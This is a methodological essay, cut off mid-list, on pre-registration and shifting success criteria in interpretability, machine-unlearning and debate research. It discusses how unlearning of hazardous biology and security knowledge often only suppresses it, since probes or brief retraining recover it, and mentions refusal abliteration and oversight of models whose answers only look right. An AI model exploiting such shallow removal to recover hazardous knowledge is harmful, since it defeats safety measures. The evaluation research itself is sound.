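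The dates of these plans are less reliable than the labels suggest. Merin recorded each registration in a private code repository and uploaded nearly all of them to GitHub before the run. The exceptions were the two accuracy checks, including the one with the 6.4-point gain. A date in a private repository is weaker evidence than one in an independent registry because the owner can change it. Merin could not recover the time of the first run for five studies.

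The second and third rows show a threshold that changed between studies. The first study measured how much better a probe could read the sum than the best control could, and the margin fell short of the 0.15 threshold. Merin registered a threshold of 0.025 for the second study, which found a margin of 0.075. The second study had tougher controls and a different scoring scale, so the old threshold was not directly comparable. But readers can't know whether someone who hadn't seen the first result would have considered 0.025 a meaningful margin. Merin discloses the change in the table and in the limitations, so readers can give the pass less weight.

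### Replacing a test that had given a positive result

Merin's third study changed the arithmetic between two versions of a problem. A friend gives Maya stickers in the first and takes them in the second, so the intermediate value is $a+b$ or $a-b$. If the model computes that value, a probe should read $a+b$ best in the first version and $a-b$ best in the second. Merin compared probe accuracies and got a score of 0.157, well above the registered 0.05.

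Merin then tried the same test on Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote down an intermediate value, when it had almost certainly computed that value. The test scored 0.017 and so missed the computation. Probes could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99% to 100% accuracy at that point, so the correct function did not stand out. The test also came close to a false positive when simulated activations that mixed the inputs without computing anything scored 0.14, not far below Ouro's score.

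The replacement measured how much of the variation in the activations each combination explained. Merin ran it on 420 simulated cases with no computed value, multiplied the highest score, 0.19, by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30. Merin then froze the method and tested it on new data. It scored 0.65 and 0.48 on new known cases in two families of models and gave no false positives on 420 fresh simulations. Merin could not score one planned control because the model was right only 78% of the time, below the required 80%. Merin substituted a different model after seeing this, which is the weakest step in the validation.

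Ouro also passed the new test, with a score of 0.63. But when Merin later trained small transformers whose workings could be checked, the test gave positive results wherever the value was present, even where the model didn't use it. It also gave one false positive in 270 new simulations. A minimum signal strength would have excluded that case, but Merin had not registered one. The paper therefore labels the test "not specific" and treats a positive result as a sign that a value is present, not that the model uses it.

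### Repairs and moved goalposts

All three researchers reported both the original failure and what they did next. Other authors have done the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that both of its registered hypotheses about a model's confidence failed, and labels nearly everything else exploratory. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) registered a rule that secondary analyses could only describe a null result and were "not a rescue of it".

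Disclosure prevents metric drift, but a disclosed change can still make a test worthless. What matters is how the researcher knows that the old instrument was faulty. A disappointing result is not enough, because a false hypothesis would produce one too. Sion and Merin both had better evidence, from cases where they knew the correct answer and the instrument missed it. The replacement must also be able to fail, and it has to be fixed before the researcher sees what it does to the hypothesis. The changes in the three studies fare differently:

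| Change | Evidence against the old version | Could the new test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| McCann's predictor | Missed effects that McCann had measured directly | Not within one model, but it could across models |
| Sion's label representation | Could not read labels printed in the prompt | Yes, but a probe could pass by elimination |
| Sion's redesigned task | A control that used elimination beat the probe | Yes |
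| Sion's chance level | A probe with no information passed every time | Yes |
| Merin's lower threshold | None beyond the near miss | Yes, but less easily |
| Merin's operation test | Missed a value the model was about to write | Yes |

By this standard, Merin's lower threshold comes closest to moving the goalposts. McCann's predictor was a sound repair, but it left the test unable to count against the hypothesis, because within one model the correlation would be 0.9995 even if the hypothesis were false. It is useful to check what result any new instrument would give in that case.

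A revised measure needs to be tested on new data, just as a new hypothesis does. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of the side effects of removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, pre-registered a cut-off for low-confidence decisions, but almost no decisions fell below it. The researchers chose a higher cut-off after seeing the data, reported both and rightly called the second exploratory.

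Even careful repairs raise the chance of a false success if researchers make them only after failures, because each retest gives a useless method another chance to pass. Researchers can offset this by reporting how many attempts they made and by examining their successes as closely as their failures. For example, Merin checked the operation test on a known case after it had given a positive result. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) went further and withdrew a complete and attractive result because the experiment had run while an explicit halt was in force. It did not reinstate that result even after a rebuilt experiment on an independent sample gave a positive result.

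## Predictions made by outsiders about interpretability results

McCann, Sion and Merin each set their own thresholds and then judged their own results. Outsiders can also fix a criterion in advance by publishing what they expect a forthcoming paper to show. There are two public examples in interpretability. A critic made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, and a research team asked readers to predict its findings about a maze-solving network before it released them.

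### How researchers first judged sparse autoencoders

A language model's activations at a given word are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. Researchers developed SAEs, which McCann used to compare models, to find directions in this space that do. With $x$ for the activations and $d_i$ for the directions, an SAE's reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

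where $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for nearly every feature. In the standard early version, training looks for the smallest value of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the use of features. A larger $\lambda$ shortens the description of each word but increases the error.

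Following this design, researchers first measured how closely the SAE rebuilt the activations, how few features it needed, and how much worse the model predicted the next word when given the rebuilt activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls such measures proxies, and argues that without progress on a useful task nobody can tell whether better scores mean better understanding. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs, later called these measures "pretty mediocre metrics" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

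Researchers also read the passages that activated a feature most strongly and judged whether they shared a theme, but this can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), in which sparse autoencoders with automatic labelling seemed to do as well on models with random weights as on trained ones, so a feature can look meaningful even in a model that has learned nothing.

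### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The paper, which applied SAEs to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper scored it the same day. This is the list in brief, from the wording that Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces:

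| | Prediction | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the output | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through SAE features beats standard cheap fine-tuning | 20% | No |
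| 5 | Running the model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from large rebuilding errors | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
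| 10 | Making arbitrary edits, not ones picked because a feature suggested them | 5% | No |

The first three resembled work in earlier papers. Most of the others were about whether SAEs could outperform an existing method.

Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) scores a paper against predictions he had made about it. The paper earned $1-p$ points for each predicted thing it did and lost $p$ points for each it did not do, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

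That score is the number of predictions that came true minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74. The shortfall is small. If the ten items were independent, his own probabilities gave a one in three chance that the paper would achieve none of the last seven, and the exact combination of results that occurred was the most likely one, at about 25%. The score also depends as much on the forecaster as on the paper. If Casper had given each of the last seven items only 5%, the same paper would have scored −0.09.

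### Did steering count?

Readers who defended the paper did not claim that it had met most of the list. One asked whether its steering examples, in which researchers changed the model's behaviour by adjusting a feature, counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments and that he had counted them under item 3, but that they did not satisfy items 6 or 10 because the researchers had not chosen a list of edits beforehand or compared SAEs with other ways of changing a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, since an SAE needs a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

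His reading of item 10 follows its wording closely. Item 6 is less clear. The prediction was about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, and he stated the requirement to compete with other methods only in his commentary, as a condition for the result to be useful. If a reader counted some of the steering as a fix, the score would rise by a full point to +0.26. With so few items, that is enough to change the verdict from below expectations to above them.

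Other readers objected to the list itself. One thought it important to know whether SAEs work on large models at all, and noted that independent researchers could run the experiments Casper wanted but couldn't test SAEs at that scale. Casper himself said that items 4 and 5 would not have been interpretability research. He reasonably answered that Anthropic presents its interpretability work as a contribution to safety, so critics may ask whether it helps engineers find and fix faults. But he also wondered whether "safety washing" better explained the work, and ten forecasts about the contents of one paper are very weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

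### A market on the same list

Casper's predictions were about a single paper. A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, extended them to the whole field. The user asked whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten predictions by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Since the first three had already happened, this required five of the remaining seven. The market probability was 16% in an earlier snapshot, and the creator resolved the market as No on 2 June 2025.

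The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the answer would have been No whether there were four more successes or none. Only 18 people traded, and the creator wrote that they presumed the eight had not happened and gave others a short time to argue otherwise, so nobody seems to have audited the year's papers. Separate questions about each item would have shown which uses of SAEs were making progress.

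Still, the terms were much firmer than those of some markets on research. Manifold's *Is superposition true?* is about the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. SAEs rely on this idea. The market's creator planned to settle it with a poll. Traders in such a market forecast what people will believe, which researchers can influence without producing better evidence.

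### How sparse autoencoders have fared since

The comparisons Casper asked for arrived in 2025, and many went against SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs for probing under difficult conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results on probing with unfamiliar data in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and made SAE research a lower priority. Even simple baselines beat SAEs on the steering benchmark AxBench, though a reply argued that SAEs could still win.

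Researchers also changed how they judge SAEs. Before Casper made his list, Marks and colleagues (2024) had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues, and he cited this as an example of what he meant by item 3. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned it into an automatic score by having a language model, instead of a person, decide which features were irrelevant. Their *SAEBench* (2025) combines eight evaluations, some of them practical tasks, and covers more than 200 SAEs.

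*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) tries to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that SAEs are a poor way to act on concepts researchers already know about but a powerful way to find ones they don't. On this view, Casper's list mostly tested the wrong thing, since only item 7, to which he gave a 5% chance, clearly required a discovery. The distinction is plausible, but it was chosen to fit results that were already known, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

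Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a valuable tool and describes a new variety. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption behind SAEs that concepts lie along separate straight directions in a model's activations. It points to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces instead.

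### Predicting a maze-solver

In 2023, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which invited readers to forecast what his team had found in the first phase of studying a neural network. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze. During training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right. Turner asked readers to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere.

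Turner favours shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals that different situations activate. The team had recorded its own predictions to guard against hindsight bias. He promised to publish the results whether or not they supported his hunches, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as a sign of success. Some questions were open, such as how the mouse would behave, and others required probabilities. The team published its results on 11 March in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

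| Question | Readers' probabilities | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Can an edit halve cheese-finding and largely spare trips to the top right? | 85%, 90%, 92% | An edit made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time |
| Does the network plan towards a single goal? | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | No, it has several |
| Can changing 0.01% of activations send the mouse to chosen places in 75% of mazes? | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | One activation often works nearby, with no overall success rate |
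| Can a probe halfway through the network locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy? | 60%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% | No result in the post |

Readers predicted the result in the first row well. For that edit, the team recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved.

On the third row, few readers expected that changing one activation out of 32,768, or 0.003%, would be enough, but the team could often attract the mouse to a nearby spot this way. The method worked less well away from the top right, and the team had not measured how often it met the 75% standard. When asked later, Turner guessed that changing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for targets towards the top left and 14% of the time for targets towards the bottom right. This evidence could support both a reader who had given 1% and one who had given 40%.

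The answer to the second row came from the team's interpretation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network has multiple goals that depend on context, as shard theory predicts. Another question, on whether there were two sub-policies, explicitly asked what "we will conclude". A reader who put 99% on "something else weirder" declined to answer that one and wrote "conclude what you want". Only the team could settle such a question, and the team favoured one answer.

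The exercise was better at exposing surprises. The team had expected the mouse to go for the cheese less often when it had to choose at a point far from the top-right corner, but its analysis showed the opposite. One reader had leaned towards the opposite result in advance, giving 35% to the direction the team expected. Another commented after publication that the result matched their intuition, because a longer walk to the corner should make the corner less attractive, but only the first reader had recorded a prediction beforehand. After a commenter warned that the analysis used closely related distances, the team checked and decided that the effect was probably a statistical artefact.

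### What nobody had to do

Casper's list required no work from Anthropic, and once other people had copied it, he could not have softened it without anyone noticing. Outsiders can also ask for a comparison that a team has little incentive to run, but they have to guess the paper's purpose and scope. In October 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, each requiring the SAE to compete with suitable existing methods, which fixed the ambiguity in item 6. A member of DeepMind's team objected that the "next paper" depends on how much a team chooses to put into one publication, and advised him to use dates instead.

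Researchers can also ignore the forecasts they collect. Turner promised a retrospective on the maze predictions, but it is not among the four posts in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023). He also acknowledged that the results post did not answer every question, and that he had included some questions to avoid giving away what the team had found. Decoy questions make sense as a test of readers' foresight, but readers can't tell whether an unanswered question was a decoy or a failed experiment. Turner also tested one of his own hunches, that moving the positive values in one part of the network would move the mouse, before writing down a prediction.

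One commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Otherwise, the commenter argued, a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption behind it. The same applies to outsiders, who may predict a result correctly for reasons unrelated to why it happened.

Forecasts are easier to interpret when researchers have registered the outcome that outsiders are predicting. In the biology trial, forecasters estimated success rates that the investigators had committed to reporting. Neither interpretability exercise had a registered outcome. Anthropic had not committed to testing any of Casper's ten items, and Turner's team saw its results before deciding which of its questions to answer.

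## Unlearning and its changing test of success

Casper fixed his ten predictions and then waited a few weeks for one paper. Unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers in this area have had the same formal goal for about a decade, but they have several times changed how they test whether a method reaches it.

### A model that never saw the data

According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. Much of the early work responded to European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. A company can delete someone's records from its database, but a model trained on them may still reflect them. Retraining the model without the records would solve the problem, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Unlearning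 methods instead adjust the existing model, aiming to make it indistinguishable from a retrained one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget (the forget set) and $D \setminus F$ everything else. An unlearning procedure succeeds if

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \approx \text{Train}(D \setminus F).$$

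Each side is a range of possible models, because training involves random choices, so retraining twice on the same data gives slightly different results. The sign $\approx$ does not specify how to measure the distance between the two sides or how much distance to accept, so researchers must choose both.

Under this definition, a model can forget successfully and still answer questions about the forgotten material. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports on a classifier that had to forget 1% of its training examples. The original model classified all of them correctly. A model retrained without them still got 75.2% right because it had learned from similar cases, and it scored about the same on new examples. Since the retrained model's score is the target, a method that drove the score to zero would miss it by about 75 points.

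The same happens with language models. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles and compared removing one article from the model with retraining the model without it. The retrained model lost some facts that appeared only in that article but still got others right, probably by inferring them from related articles.

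### Four tests in turn

Researchers first tested whether a language model could still answer questions about the removed material. Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped this work. TOFU uses invented biographies, MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and WMDP uses four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A model that has become useless also fails these questions, so researchers checked whether it kept its other abilities. Later they tested whether the knowledge came back after a little more training, and whether it was still detectable inside the model.

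*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to several models, which makes the first three tests easy to compare. (This is Peter Triantafillou of Warwick, not Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind, who led the paper on untraining.) The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The general knowledge column shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

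| Model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Biology after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 66.3% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 26.9% | 24.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 60.4% | 68.7% |
| RSV | 70.5% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse on the forget set to make its answers there worse. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on other material to limit the damage. Both reduced the biology score to the level of guessing, which is the best possible result if only a low score counts. But both also wrecked the model, reducing its general knowledge score to the same level.

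RMU, which distorts the model's internal activations on the forbidden subject, did much better on the second test. The biology score fell by more than half, while general knowledge lost only two points. But after a fixed amount of further training, the biology score returned to 69.4%, almost exactly where it had started. Ataee and Triantafillou did not include a retrained model in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much a model that had never learned the biology would have gained from the same training. Still, the recovery suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

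The last column is misleading if read alone. Gradient ascent shows no recovery because the model was too damaged to recover, and RSV shows none because it had removed nothing. A researcher who registered only "gains less than two points after further training" as the success criterion would pass both methods and fail RMU. The relearning test therefore has to be used together with the first two tests.

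Researchers still publish methods that pass the early tests but fail when the model is trained on the forgotten material again. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that had the best combined score for forgetting and keeping on one TOFU test, 0.970 against 0.828 for the next best of eight. An appendix reports that both methods do worse after this retraining. Ghosal and colleagues found that fewer than ten training steps could reverse ordinary unlearning of the Harry Potter books. Their own method resists this, but it can't be applied to models that have already been trained, because it gives each source its own small set of neurons during the original training.

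### Looking for traces inside the model

The fourth test uses probes, the small classifiers that Sion and Merin trained to read information from a model's activations. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one of ten classes. After unlearning with a method called Random Label, the model never identified the forgotten class and still got 93% of the other images right, so it passed the first two tests. A probe on its last internal layer identified the forgotten class 92% of the time, compared with 94% in the original model. Gao and colleagues explain that such methods mostly break the link between the model's internal features and its final answer, and leave the features nearly intact.

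A probe identified the missing class 77% of the time in the retrained model, which was never trained on that class, so even that model would fail a test requiring the probe to find nothing. The features that separate the other nine classes evidently help to separate the tenth, and the probe itself is trained on labelled examples of that class. Compared with the 77% baseline, Random Label left too much information about the class. Probe accuracy for another method, NegGrad+, was 67%, which means it removed more than it should have.

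When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 classes, the order changed. The probe scored 85% on the retrained model, 79% on Random Label and 75% on the original model. The retrained model appeared to contain more information about the missing class than the original model, which was trained on it. Random Label would fail a criterion of "no more trace than the retrained model" in the first experiment but pass it in the second.

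This makes some striking results harder to interpret. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports four methods with almost no correct answers on the forgotten class and probe scores between 70% and 83%. Those scores would be close to ideal if the retrained model scored about 77%, as in Gao and colleagues' first experiment. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models. Its probes, trained on each layer's activations, recovered supposedly removed content on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even from models that could not answer the multiple-choice questions. These results also need to be compared with what the same probes recover from a model that never saw the content.

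*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) compared unlearned models with retrained ones after removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in a large image collection. The better methods came close to the retrained model on accuracy. But the internal representations of every unlearned model were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's, and the methods ranked in a different order on this measure. A team that picked its measure after seeing both sets of results could therefore pick which method won.

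### The first test is still the usual one

Harder tests have existed for some time, but Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers still most often judge unlearning in language models by output failure, meaning that the model no longer gives the expected answer. Researchers measure this by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, or by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and treat lower scores as better. Methods designed to block answers have an advantage because they optimise these measures directly. As these methods rise in the rankings, "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression, and methods that come closer to the retrained model can look worse.

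Yoon and colleagues' review of the main benchmarks partly supports this. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and MUSE does so for its privacy test. But MUSE also counts lower overlap with the original text as better without comparing it with a retrained model's, and WMDP and RWKU use no retrained model. They do not count how many papers rely on output failure, so "most common" is their reading of the field. The examples do show that suppression can score well.

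Their best example is a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. It could refuse every question behind those solutions and still keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. A test on those questions would show complete success, although a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics.

One objection is that users often care only about what the system reveals. If a model never discloses a person's address, it may not matter whether the address remains in its weights. Yoon and colleagues accept preventing disclosure as a legitimate goal but say that researchers should not call it unlearning, and note that paraphrased questions or slight further training often bring the information back. A second objection is that nobody can retrain the largest models for every experiment. They reply that researchers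 can use a substitute and say so, for example by retraining only the last stage of training, in which the model saw the material.

A model retrained without the examples to be removed may be the wrong target, because it will still give the same information if that information appears elsewhere in the training data. That is fine for a privacy request about one document, but not for a team trying to make a model ignorant of weapons. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of specific examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept, including examples that the researchers did not list. The right comparison for untraining is a model trained without the listed examples, while for unlearning it is a model trained without any example of the concept.

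The two groups want to reserve the same term for different goals. Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for deleting a listed set of data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Until the field agrees on a meaning, a researcher who promises "successful unlearning" in a registration hasn't specified which goal they mean, and could fail at one and claim to have been pursuing the other.

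The choice also determines which tests are suitable. A membership inference test checks whether an outsider can tell that a particular example was in the training data. It suits untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model could pass the test for every listed example and still retain knowledge of the dangerous subject. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods barely changed the models' internal workings on TOFU, which could mean that removing TOFU's biographies requires little change or that the methods failed.

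### Harder tests and easier ones

Unlearning researchers changed their tests in response to results, but this was mostly not metric drift, because they made the changes openly. The new tests were also harder, and methods that had looked successful began to fail. If the field had committed in 2024 to accuracy on the forget questions as its only measure of success, gradient ascent would still be at the top of the table above, even though it ruins the model.

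That is a strong reason not to freeze a field's measures, but a weaker argument against registration, which binds only one study. A team that registered the forget questions in 2024 could have reported the result on them, then run a relearning test and reported its result too.

Some changes have made success easier. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that used TOFU but dropped the comparison with the retrained model, judging forgetting only by whether the model still produced the answer. Because the benchmark's name stayed the same, a reader might reasonably assume that the results meant the same thing as in the original paper. If those papers did not mention the omission, dropping the comparison resembles metric drift much more closely than the move to relearning tests does.

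New measures need more scrutiny when they arrive with a method designed to do well on them. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, criticise earlier relearning tests for timing recovery in seconds, which reveals little about how the model relearns. Their replacement adds up how far the model's error stays above its lowest possible level over $K$ steps of further training:

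$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left(\text{error after } t \text{ steps} - \text{lowest possible error}\right).$$

They then introduce a method inspired by maximising this quantity, and report that it beats existing methods on both the new measure and the older ones. The criticism of timing is fair, and the results on the older measures help their case. But under the retrained-model standard, the delay should match the retrained model's, while Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better. A model with a very high starting error on the forget set accumulates a larger sum, so further damage to its performance on that set could raise its score above the retrained model's.

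Researchers can help readers tell whether a new test is better or just convenient by running it on the older methods and on a retrained model, and by reporting scores from the old test beside the new ones. It also helps if someone else proposed the new test.

### A criterion that nobody could meet

Suppose a team wants to register an experiment in which a language model must forget a set of documents. It writes 1,000 four-option questions about them. A reference model, retrained without the documents, scores 28%, slightly better than guessing because some answers are easy to infer. The team registers that its method succeeds if the whole 95% interval for the difference between the unlearned model's score and the reference model's score lies between −3 and +3 points.

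The margin has to apply on both sides of chance. A model that scored 15% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, would be avoiding the right answers, which it can do only if it can distinguish them from the wrong ones.

This looks like a careful plan, but no method could succeed under it. If both models have a true accuracy of 28% and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

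$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, about 3.9 points either side. Even if the two models scored exactly the same, the interval would run from −3.9 to +3.9 and would not fit inside a margin of 3. For it to fit, the number of questions $n$ must satisfy

$$n > 2 \times 0.28 \times 0.72 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}721.$$

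With more than 1,700 questions, success is possible but not likely, because the measured scores will rarely be identical. The next table shows how often two models with the same true accuracy would meet the criterion. It includes the sizes of two WMDP question sets, which Ataee and Triantafillou used in full.

| Questions per model | 95% interval, either side | Chance that equal models pass |
|---|---|---|
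| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0% |
| 1,273 (WMDP biology) | 3.5 points | 0% |
| 1,987 (WMDP computer security) | 2.8 points | 12% |
| 3,000 | 2.3 points | 47% |
| 4,700 | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 6,000 | 1.6 points | 91% |

The team could write more questions, though rewording 1,000 questions six times does not produce 6,000 independent ones. It could widen the margin to about 6.5 points, which would give equal models an 80% chance of passing with 1,000 questions but would also make it easier for a model that had kept some of the knowledge to pass. It could compare the models question by question. With 1,000 questions, the interval for this paired comparison can fit within 3 points if exactly one model is right on fewer than about 23% of them. If the models' errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on about 40%, and the team can't know the real figure before it has the results. It could also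 use a 90% interval, as standard equivalence tests do, which lowers the minimum number of questions to a little over 1,200. The team has to decide which of these to do before scoring the models.

Asking more questions doesn't remove the variation between retrained models. The classifier that scored 75.2% on its forget set varied by 1.2 points between runs. If the 1.2 points is a standard deviation, about one pair of retrained models in twelve would differ by more than 3 points.

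### Thresholds that failed their own reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts, some to forget and some to keep, and trained matching reference models on only the facts to keep. They produced 820 unlearned models across 45 combinations of model and random seed. Only 3 met fixed limits on forgetting, on damage to the kept facts and on a relearning check.

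Yang and Yeung then ran the same tests on the reference models, and only 1 of the 45 passed. Even the original models, which had learned the kept facts and lost nothing, met the limit on kept facts in only 4 cases. Before the run, they had written down what each possible result would mean, and under those rules this result meant dropping the limits. Without the check, they might have concluded that almost no method works.

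They had also used a test that no candidate could fail. It compared a model's performance on four forgotten facts with that on four facts it had never learned. Eight results can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. With up to 20 candidates to check at once, the test needed a p-value below 1/400 to reject any of them, so it rejected none of the 820. After Yang and Yeung increased the number of never-learned facts to 16, it rejected 498.

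Their replacement margins allowed each model to differ from the reference by as much as independently retrained models differ from one another. This time 38 of the 820 passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. But 29 of the 38 came from one family of models, which had the widest margin because its retraining was the least consistent. With the narrowest margin applied to every family, 4 passed. Basing the margin on retraining noise is sensible, but researchers should also register a maximum margin, because otherwise unstable training makes the test easier to pass.

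### The revised registration

The team can now write a plan that a good method has a fair chance of passing:

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model behaves as if it had never trained on the listed documents. Removing the whole subject is not claimed |
| Reference | A model trained from the same starting point, with the same settings, without the documents |
| Primary outcome | Share of 6,000 four-option questions about the documents answered correctly |
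| Format | Exact prompts, with every question asked in four option orders and the scores averaged |
| Criterion | The 95% interval for the difference from the reference lies within 3 points either side |
| Other abilities | The same margin on 6,000 general-knowledge questions |
| Relearning | The same margin on the forget questions after both models receive the same fixed amount of further training |
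| Internal traces | Probe scores for the unlearned, original and reference models, reported without a pass mark |
| Controls | The original model must fail the primary criterion, and a second retrained model must pass it |
| Verdict | Met, not met, or "test unsuitable" if either control gives the wrong result |

The order of the answer options matters because a model can learn to avoid an answer in one order only. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. When unlearned models got a forget question wrong in the original order, they answered it correctly in every other order tested 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

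The internal test has no pass mark because Gao and colleagues' two experiments suggest that nobody yet knows what a good one would be. The other three conditions can fail even a perfect method. If such a method had a 91% chance of passing each of them, and the results were independent, it would pass all three only about 75% of the time. The plan should still say that all three are required, or a team that passed two could decide afterwards that the third had been optional. Even without variation between training runs, the second retrained model would fail by chance in about one study in eleven, so the team should say in advance whether it will then retrain another or stop.

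The claim, the reference, the questions and the margin have to stay fixed once anyone has scored the unlearned model. The team may still correct a wrong answer in the answer key if whoever decides on the correction can't see how each model answered. The team may also add a robustness test that another group publishes during the study, or try a different probe. If it hasn't seen any results from the new test or probe, it files a dated amendment with the new measure and threshold. If it already has results, it labels the analysis exploratory.

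Suppose the team learns after scoring that its relearning test was too mild to restore knowledge even in a model known to have kept it. The team reports the registered result first, then describes the fault and how they found it. They run a stronger version on the unlearned model, the reference and every rival method, report both sets of scores, and list the change as a deviation. A later study with a new forget set can register the stronger test from the start.

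## Debate experiments and the choice of comparison

Debate research has no agreed ideal comparison like the one in unlearning, a model that never saw the forgotten data. Researchers can measure the same debates against several reasonable baselines, and their conclusion about debate depends on which one they use.

Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly on judgments of their answers by people or other models. If the judge misses errors, training rewards answers that only look right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. For example, a judge who can't review a long program can still check a single input on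 which one debater claims the program fails.

To test this, experimenters have a strong model play the debaters and a weaker model or a non-expert play the judge. The usual measure is the judge's accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Whether 65% accuracy after a debate is a good result depends on the comparison.

### Four baselines

Experimenters have mainly used four comparisons:

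- The judge alone answers the same question with no help.
- The judge's prior belief is the answer that the same judge gave before the debate.
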